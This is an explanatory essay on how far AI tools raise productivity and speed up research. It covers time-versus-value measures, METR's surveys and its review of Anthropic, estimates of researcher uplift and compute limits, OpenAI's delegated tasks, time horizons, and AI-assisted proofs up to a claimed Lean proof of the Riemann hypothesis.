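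One of Epoch AI's estimates is hard to interpret as time saved. Epoch AI looked at 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated that on 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributor's work would have taken more than 24 hours by hand. Nobody could have done that much by hand in a day, so the estimate can't measure how much longer the contributor would have worked that day without AI.

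### Getting from hours to value

How much value a time saving adds depends partly on how easily one task can replace another. Cunningham calculated the effect of AI making tasks that take up 10% of a person's time five times faster. The result also depends on whether the 10% was measured before or after the person started using AI.

| How the tasks fit together | Gain if 10% was the share before AI | Gain if 10% is the share with AI |
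|---|---|---|
| Needed in fixed proportions | 8.7% | 40% |
| Share of time on each stays the same | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Fairly easy to swap | 40% | 8.7% |

The last column matters for transcripts, which record what people do now. A log showing that some work takes 10% of a person's week is consistent with both a large and a small gain from AI. If tasks are needed in fixed proportions, that work must have taken about 36% of the person's time before, so AI has freed up a lot of time. If tasks are fairly easy to swap, it took only about 2% before. The person does more of it now because it became faster, and has gained much less.

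Cunningham thinks his own case is mostly the second kind. He imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours without it. On paper, he would be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, but he says he mostly uses AI for things he otherwise wouldn't spend time on, such as fact checking, literature reviews and charts.

He suggests two ways to find out how much people are substituting. Researchers could ask people to list the tasks they would choose with AI and without it. Or they could add a short artificial delay to each AI task, such as a minute of CAPTCHA puzzles, and see which tasks people drop. The second test seems better to readers who distrust surveys, since it relies on what people do instead of what they say they would do.

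An estimate based on tasks that predate AI can still be wrong if its task categories are too broad. Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated in 2025 that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. METR thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high, even though using a pre-AI task list should give a lower bound, because people can substitute within a category. For example, one category covers invoices, reports, memos and letters. If people ask Claude for many more memos of the kind it writes quickly, the speedup measured from their requests will be fivefold, even though the rest of the category may take nearly as long as before.

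Data on finished software also show activity rising more than value. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. More apps reached app stores, but downloads and user reviews did not rise to match.

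Besides substitution, bottlenecks could also explain why faster tasks don't lead to more valuable work. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a study of 718 firms, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that after firms adopted coding agents, code reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. A programmer could be working on the same things as before and still deliver little more, because every change has to wait for a reviewer. Demirer and colleagues found that activity rose 180% but releases rose only 30%, which looks more like a bottleneck, while the extra apps that few people downloaded look more like Cadillac tasks.

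### METR's survey of technical workers

The 349 people who answered METR's survey of February to April 2026 included 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. One question asked about speed, meaning the difference in how long tasks take. Three asked about value:

- how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work" to last month's;
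- how many copies of themselves, without access to AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value of their work they would have produced without AI.

The first value question is close to how Cunningham and Whitfill measure value in time. The researcher with tasks A and B should answer "two months", even though last month's tasks would have taken her two and a half months.

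The median speed uplift was 3, while the median value uplifts were 1.4 to 2. The model predicts a gap in this direction if people have shifted towards tasks that AI makes quick. METR had expected a bigger gap, with more cases like the academic's website. METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median response was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5.

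The 2% response rate to METR's emails is one good reason not to take the numbers literally, although METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average, which may have brought in some less enthusiastic people. Answers to the value questions were also inconsistent. Someone who would have needed two months should have produced half the value in one, but answers to the first and third questions did not fit this pattern. METR removed 10 respondents for inconsistent or impossible answers, and the median for speed is sensitive to the cutoff it used.

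METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in value. METR weakly favours the explanation that they gave more realistic answers because they knew about its earlier trial. But they may have overcorrected, or their work may offer fewer chances to use AI well. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two. METR did not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of the seven, though its doubts about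 several of them rested on its own impressions.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it used Claude to guess respondents' salaries and partly because employers, who get much of the benefit, might pay quite different amounts.

The survey's value figures still depend on people imagining a month without AI, and people have been poor at imagining work without it even for single tasks. METR recommends that AI companies also ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge a colleague's gains more realistically than the colleague does.

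### Valuable work that speed measures miss

Speed gains can also understate AI's value, because AI sometimes lets people do valuable things they could not realistically have done before. A study that times only their old tasks will not measure this.

Even a study of new tasks can underestimate the gain in value if it uses the wrong person's time for the work without AI. Suppose a biologist who can't program spends two hours of a 40-hour week getting an agent to analyse a dataset, and the answer is worth 20 hours of her ordinary work to her laboratory. An experienced programmer could have done the analysis by hand in four hours. If the study uses the programmer's time, as METR's transcript study did, her speed uplift is (38 + 4)/40, or 1.05, while her uplift in value is (38 + 20)/40, or 1.45. If it uses her own time, her speed uplift is larger than her uplift in value, because she would first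 have had to learn to program. If that took 200 hours, her speed uplift on new tasks would be almost 6, which is correct but doesn't help much in estimating her uplift in value.

Value can also jump when work passes a threshold. Suppose a grant application needs 44 hours of work, but only 40 working hours remain before the deadline. A speedup of 1.1 times lets the researcher finish the application, which would be useless if incomplete. Doing a tenth more work then adds far more than a tenth to the value, so Cunningham and Whitfill's assumption about doubling fails and the gain in value can exceed both measures of speed.

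Another reason the argument about Cadillac tasks is weaker in research is that researchers often don't know what a piece of work is worth until they have done it. The argument uses the fact that people did not do something before as evidence that it was not worth much, which makes sense for a personal app whose owner knows roughly how useful it would be. In the March interview, Tao said AI had solved about 50 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, almost all of which had practically no literature. The typical solution combined an obscure technique with an existing result. Mathematicians may have neglected these problems because they cared little about them, or because nobody knew that a solution was within reach.

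Tao added that systematic tests of AI tools on such problems had found a success rate of only 1% or 2% per problem. At that rate, a mathematician who has a model try one problem a day would usually get no solutions in a month, and METR's questions about value covered a single month.

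## How much AI speeds up machine-learning research

A company that builds AI models wants to know how much each employee gets done and how quickly its models are improving. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies one person's effective research labour, and it is much the same as uplift in value. R&D acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up a whole research effort. It is usually smaller than researcher uplift because progress also depends on compute.

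Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts rough numbers on this. Redwood, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, assumes that

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Algorithmic progress means getting better models from the same compute. If AI makes all researchers four times as fast as they would be without it, and the compute for experiments stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. But Redwood attributes only about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the other third to using more compute for training, which faster researchers do not change. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75 times as fast. To double it, researchers would have to be about 5.3 times as fast.

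The exponents are judgements rather than measurements. Redwood also finds labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible. With those values, a fourfold uplift would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 2.1 or 1.3, respectively.

Redwood defines "four times as fast" by imagining a company whose employees have no AI but do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, at four times the normal speed. This speedup is worth more than having four times as many employees, who would have to coordinate with each other. A fourfold uplift on new tasks would be a weaker claim.

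### Kwa's estimate from merged code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the figure to estimate what it might imply about how much AI speeds up researchers. The estimate is his own, and others at METR disagree with it.

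Kwa starts from a simple formula:

value of research = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

This is the formula √(A × B) from the earlier example, with code as one of the two tasks. The exponent on code is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it to one half, roughly the median of the values that the people he asked found reasonable. If code output rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

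With Redwood's exponents, a researcher uplift of 2.8 makes research progress 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Kwa does not go on to calculate overall progress, but if a third of it comes from larger training runs, as Redwood assumes, it is only about 1.5 times as fast. Anthropic had said in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress, and Kwa considers that consistent with a researcher uplift well above 2.

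The formula assumes that researchers keep spending half their time on code, but Kwa found that the uplift changes little without that assumption. If faster code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers would move time away from coding. AI must then have made coding at least 23 times faster for output to rise eightfold, and the time this frees up gives an uplift of 2.75. If code can replace most other work, researchers would code nearly all day, so a speedup of 4.2 would explain the extra code and give an uplift of 3.07. The two results are similar because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4), the point at which the effects of the different speedup and the different share of time spent coding cancel.

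The uplift depends much more on the share of time spent coding. If that share is 30%, the uplift is 8^0.3, or 1.9, and if it is 70%, the uplift is 4.3. Kwa fixed the share at half for simplicity and says a more thorough analysis should vary it.

### Wordier code, barely useful code and poor use of time

The estimates above treat a line of code from 2026 as equal to a line from 2024, but it may not be, since models can use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and their changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a central figure, which he calls sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold increase and an uplift of 2.1. In a version of the model where AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, the uplift is between 1.8 and 2.1.

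Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Code per person then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times the old level, though newer models do not seem much wordier than earlier ones. But he adds that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it get longer.

Some of the extra code may also be of little use. Kwa's examples of these "Cadillac tasks" from METR include charting every dependency in a project and redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single check. Since AI makes most such tasks less than 25 times faster, Kwa estimates that each hour of manual work it replaces is worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour, which is a very low minimum.

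Even that lower bound holds only if people spend their time well. Programming with agents can be fun, and researchers may do more of it than their projects need. Kwa thinks this problem grows as the tools improve, whereas the discount for wordiness stays closer to constant.

His own central guess is an uplift of about 2.5. He thinks a figure below 2 would require very large effects from wordiness, useless code or bad use of time. But two moderate effects together could also bring it below 2. If half of the new code is nearly worthless and the rest is 1.83 times as wordy, the real increase is 2.2-fold and the uplift is 1.5. The uplift could also be higher than Kwa's main figure of 2.8, which assumes that AI does nothing for the half of research that isn't coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as productive, the figure rises to 3.2. The code count is therefore consistent with an uplift of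 anywhere from about 1.5 to a little over 3 in the middle of 2026.

### Staff surveys

Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large gains. The average was 50% in August 2025. A commentator quoted by LessWrong user wunan puts the median at 2 times and the mean above 3 times among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, but suspects these numbers are inflated. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway.

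That last condition should exclude some Cadillac tasks. Anthropic still expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because METR found that developers judge their own speed badly.

Redwood had more basic complaints about the fourfold figure. When Anthropic first published it, readers could not tell what "productivity" meant, what the survey question was or how long people had spent answering it. Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would also say something closer to 1.5 than 4. Anthropic had also estimated that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one it observed. If the observed uplift was 4, doubling would take an uplift of 40, but by Redwood's formula a 40-fold uplift would make overall progress more than five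 times as fast. Either Anthropic was using a very different model of research, or its survey measured something other than researcher uplift.

METR (2026) had similar objections to a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. It criticised the survey's sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the evidence that Anthropic summarised but did not make public.

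The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 OpenAI staff, in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they were comparing this with having no agents, 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without, a gain of roughly 1.7 times, far below 4. The equivalent researcher uplift would be even lower, because extra people help less than extra speed. People may answer more carefully when they have to imagine losing colleagues, although the choice was hypothetical.

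### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, which is a measure of research output, whereas code counts and surveys measure what goes into research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. It did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

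METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one number. Since October 2025, the AECI of Anthropic's models has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval comes from one way of analysing the scores. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests the estimate of 1.4 is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look too fast, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR would not be surprised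 by a figure near 1.3 or near 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably mattered when it began in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

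Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

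Some evidence suggests that the redactions don't hide a smaller speedup. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it allowed that the true factor might exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

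### Other explanations for the faster progress

METR had no control group. It compared Anthropic with its own past, so anything else that changed in late 2025 could explain part of the result.

The most serious alternative explanation is that Anthropic changed how it trained its models. After METR's report came out, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a pseudonymous writer's running page of short posts, pointed out that OpenAI's scores on the public index had started to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents for the faster rise, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed one of similar size in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement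 learning a year later.

This might also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer, since the baseline would then include OpenAI's fast period. METR partly agrees about the beginning of the acceleration. It claims that AI is the main reason the faster pace has continued, but its grounds for that are redacted, and readers can't settle the question from the public evidence.

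The shape of the curve is uncertain too. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways. A one-off jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fits the scores quite well. If the faster growth starts ten weeks later, the figure is 1.69 times. dprkay thinks progress is now about twice as fast but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026, and adds that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise. Two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's report called hiring an important factor, and one of them thought it was the biggest.

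Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that data from public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate, but that data from unreleased internal models rule this out. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa had used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so not everyone in the field already held METR's conclusion.

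### Cotra's inference to a tenfold uplift

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reverses Kwa's calculation, using the pace of a company's progress to estimate how much faster its researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

She starts from the claim that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The doubts about METR's assessment apply both to the size of this speedup and to how much of it is due to AI. They matter more here because every later step magnifies them.

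Cotra then separates training compute from the improvements that researchers discover, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". A multiplier of 2 means that a company gets as much out of its compute as it previously would have from twice the amount. If training compute grows at its old rate and overall progress becomes twice as fast, the multipliers must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Redwood's split between algorithms and training compute also gives 2.5. Because AI may not account for all of the speedup, Cotra continues with a range of 2 to 3.

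Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour when compute is fixed. Under this assumption, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

This step is very sensitive to the exponent. The table uses Redwood's two-thirds share for algorithms and the exponents Redwood finds plausible, with Cotra's value of 0.5 in the middle.

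| Overall speedup due to AI | Speedup of algorithms | Uplift needed, labour exponent 0.7 | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.8 |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 10.9 |
| 2 times | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |

The calculation also assumes that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but labour would account for less of the progress if Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments than the old trend, or if AI has reduced the compute each experiment needs. The second is quite likely. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up some code that trains a small model, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic warns that these are not real-world training speedups, but any real saving of this kind would let researchers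 run more experiments on the same chips.

Finally, Cotra accounts for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so a company needs a growing uplift just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks, the required uplift has probably grown from between 4 and 9 to about 10. She gives no derivation for this figure and says the true value could be substantially higher or lower.

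She notes that it agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who say that internal models now speed them up by a factor of about 12. This is weak support, because reports of the same kind put the speedup at 4 in March, when Redwood's guess was 1.55.

Under Kwa's formula, the value of research rises tenfold only if the increase in code multiplied by the increase in other work comes to 100. With eight times as much code, other work would have to be 12.5 times as productive, and even with 20 times as much code, five times as productive. AI would therefore have to greatly speed up deciding what to test, interpreting results and discussing them. Models improved a good deal between July and November, so this isn't impossible, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. A three- to sixfold uplift fits the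 public evidence at least as well as a tenfold one.

### How much compute limits progress

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that compute is not a strict limit on progress at Anthropic. Labour there grew much faster than before and compute did not, yet progress roughly doubled. If compute were a strict limit, better labour would hardly have helped, much as faster coding hardly changed the pace of Ines's laboratory. Davidson takes this to rule out the strong views about bottlenecks that he has seen some economists defend.

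Compute could still become the limit later, which Davidson always thought more likely. Researchers can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and fix bugs before they waste a run, but these savings presumably run out at some point. Some algorithms may also work only at a larger scale, so nobody could discover or benefit from them without larger training runs. Davidson counts METR's failure to find any bottleneck as evidence against this. The details of METR's bottleneck analysis are redacted.

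His argument depends on AI having caused the acceleration. If Anthropic's models improved faster because reinforcement learning made progress easier, the episode shows little about whether labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Davidson accepts this trade-off. People who doubt that AI was the cause should instead conclude that a given amount of research effort produces more progress than they thought.

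Companies also make progress by buying more compute, which Kwa notes is tripling every year. With an exponent of 0.45, that alone multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 each year. This growth began before AI assistants existed, so it should be counted as progress that would have happened without them.

People sometimes become the bottleneck. As Anthropic's engineers merged more code, human review began to hold them back, and staff now come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If review takes 10% of a project's time and gets no faster, the project can never go more than ten times as fast as before.

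### OpenAI's delegated tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026) estimates that, without help, the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks delegated to them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, The Rundown AI reports a rise from 13% to 35%.

The average combines kinds of work with very different results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Someone who monitors training runs and someone who writes inference code could therefore disagree about how useful agents are, even if both describe their experience accurately.

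The time agents save depends on how long it takes to explain tasks and check results, as well as on how often the agents succeed. Suppose a researcher delegates ten three-hour tasks and spends half an hour on each to explain it and check the result. The agents complete 4.6 of them on average, and she does the other 5.4 by hand. She spends 5 + 16.2 = 21.2 hours instead of 30, so she is about 1.4 times as fast on these tasks. She would save more time if failed attempts gave her a useful start, or if she learned to delegate only the tasks that agents are good at. If explaining and checking took an hour and a half per task, she would save no time.

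OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the increase could reflect better models, better choices about what to delegate, or both. Better choices also save time, but they don't mean the agents can do more.

Usage has grown even faster than success. In October the median researcher's agent use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, compared with the 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday that OpenAI reported in September. Running time doesn't measure the quality of the work, though, and researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about "AI slop". In September OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

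Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. It estimates that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate.

### What time horizons add

These company figures all rest on private data, so they are harder to check than METR's tests of publicly available models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

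Anthropic gives an earlier doubling time of seven months. Shortening that to 3.6 months makes the rate about 1.9 times as high, which matches METR's estimate for AECI. However, the two figures cover different developers and periods, and neither shows what caused the change.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons are uncertain partly because no human tester succeeded on some tasks, so the lengths of those tasks are estimates. METR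 may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time and has not been tested.

Time horizons show that agents can take on much longer pieces of a project than they could a year ago, so 2025 estimates of researcher uplift are out of date. Time horizons don't provide a new estimate, however, because a researcher who delegates a 27-hour task to a model with a 27-hour horizon will get a failed attempt half the time, and may need hours to find out whether the attempt failed.

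### Whether faster benchmark gains count as better research

A company that sells models does research to make better models, so a benchmark index is closer to what it values than a count of code or papers. As with those counts, though, a company can raise the index without improving what it is meant to measure.

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. The three measures on which Epoch AI saw acceleration across the industry were also mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers and companies can therefore train models directly for the tasks with reinforcement learning. Some of the faster growth may come from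 companies getting better at improving performance on tasks that are easy to grade.

"Twice as fast" also makes sense only if a point gained on the scale this year represents as much improvement as a point gained in 2024, and nobody has a way to establish this for general ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (models get nearly everything right), which makes further progress harder to see.

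Anthropic argues that the distinction between faster execution and better research matters less in machine learning than elsewhere. In its view, ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI agents that do this work quickly are improving the research itself, even if people still choose every direction.

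The argument is fairly convincing for the next model, since Anthropic's models seem to have improved faster with agents doing much of this work. It is less convincing for models several generations later, which may depend on an idea nobody has had yet. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the results fell far short of a recent method designed by humans. A benchmark index would not show that shortfall for years, because companies can keep improving their scores with existing methods.

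## Faster proofs and mathematical understanding

AI has cut the time it takes to find and check some proofs from years to days, but it has done much less to shorten the time people need to understand them. How much this helps mathematics depends on what mathematicians want a proof for. A company that trains AI models gets most of what it wants from a better model, even if nobody can explain why it is better, but mathematicians disagree about whether a proof that nobody understands is similarly useful.

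There appears to be no controlled or timed study of mathematicians working with and without AI. The evidence on time comes from mathematicians' descriptions of their own work, AI companies' announcements and the dates on public proofs. None of it shows how long the same work would have taken without AI.

### Where AI saves time and where it adds work

AI probably saves the least time in choosing a problem. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect people to keep formulating and ranking questions even if models become so strong that human help hardly affects the results, though they accept that AI may eventually do this better too. AI may even slow the choice down, because a doctoral problem has to last a student for years, and a supervisor now has to guess which problems a model won't solve before the student does.

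The time savings are larger for searching the literature, computing examples and drawing plots. Terence Tao's fivefold estimate in March 2026 was based on these extras, and he was still doing the hardest part himself.

By the autumn, models could often do the hardest part too. Etingof and Gerovitch, of MIT's mathematics department, wrote on 5 October that a model can produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. They add that successes alone don't show how many attempts failed, or how much computing and guidance the successful ones needed.

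Checking a model's failed proofs can take a mathematician a lot of time. Suppose a model solves one in fifty of the problems she gives it, roughly the rate Tao reported for systematic tests on Erdős's problems, and writes a convincing but wrong proof for each of the others. If she needs half an hour to find each mistake, she spends 24.5 hours reading wrong proofs for every correct one, however fast the model works. If the model has to write its proofs in Lean, the computer rejects the wrong ones, so she doesn't have to read them.

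Writing proofs in Lean used to be so slow that it was impractical. A proof on paper leaves out steps that a human reader can fill in, and SiliconANGLE explains that Lean developers had to add them all by hand. Mathematicians expected a formal version of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take several years. Anthropic says its researchers used an internal model to finish a version with 13 million lines of code in 11 days.

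Eleven days is calendar time, which is a poor measure of how many hours people worked. The several years were only a forecast, and people would presumably have written something shorter and easier to reuse. But even if the job would have taken people only a tenth of the three years, it still went about ten times as fast. Of all the stages of a mathematician's work, this one has the clearest evidence of a large time saving.

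AI can also speed up the checking of ordinary written proofs. In November the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. A human referee might take months to read a draft of that length.

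After a proof has been checked, somebody still has to work out what it means. Anthropic describes an earlier and smaller result that Claude found about the zeta function, the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. One staff member worked with Claude on a formal proof, which established that the result was correct. Meanwhile, two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, still had to study the result to understand it and see how it related to earlier work.

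Part of the time that AI appears to save comes from skipping work, which other mathematicians then have to do. Tao and 24 other Fields medallists complain that AI solutions often come out in a rush, before anyone has had time to write them up properly, separate out the new methods or cite earlier work.

### What disclosures of AI use can show

Mathematicians now disclose AI use in a far larger share of their papers than they did in the spring. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in April 2026. In August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported that by late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions.

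Part of the increase may come from mathematicians becoming more willing to admit that they use AI. But if use had stayed the same, their willingness would have had to grow sixfold in four months. Since models also improved dramatically over the summer, much of the increase probably reflects greater use.

Actual use is probably higher than disclosed use. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Disclosure Tax* describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to colleagues, but hesitate to mention it in a paper for fear of being judged. In science as a whole, disclosure has been much rarer. He and Bu's *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge* (2025) studied 5,114 journals and found a dramatic rise in AI-assisted writing, although 70% of the journals had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026)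 describes what appears to be the same study, in which only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 declared the use of AI writing tools. That is about one in 40 of the papers the researchers suspected of using them.

Mathematicians who use AI must disclose it more often than one time in 40. At that rate, even April's 4% would mean that 160% of mathematics papers had used AI, which is impossible.

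Disclosures show very little about how much time AI saves or wastes. An author who asked a model to correct the English and one who asked it for the whole proof both count as having acknowledged AI. Epoch AI's 6% is more informative, but a substantial contribution could have saved an afternoon or a year, or made possible a paper that nobody would otherwise have written. The counts also miss work that never became a preprint, such as when a mathematician gives up after two weeks on a model's wrong proof, or drops a project on the first day because a model found the answer in an old journal.

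### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to almost all complex numbers, and its zeros, the points where it equals 0, carry detailed information about the prime numbers. Riemann hypothesized that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on the line where the real part of *s* is 1/2. If so, the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x, which is about as accurate as such an estimate could be.

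On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website, announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, and it also covered a generalisation of the hypothesis to related functions. Alpöge estimated that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, which would take about 17 years to read at 40 pages a day.

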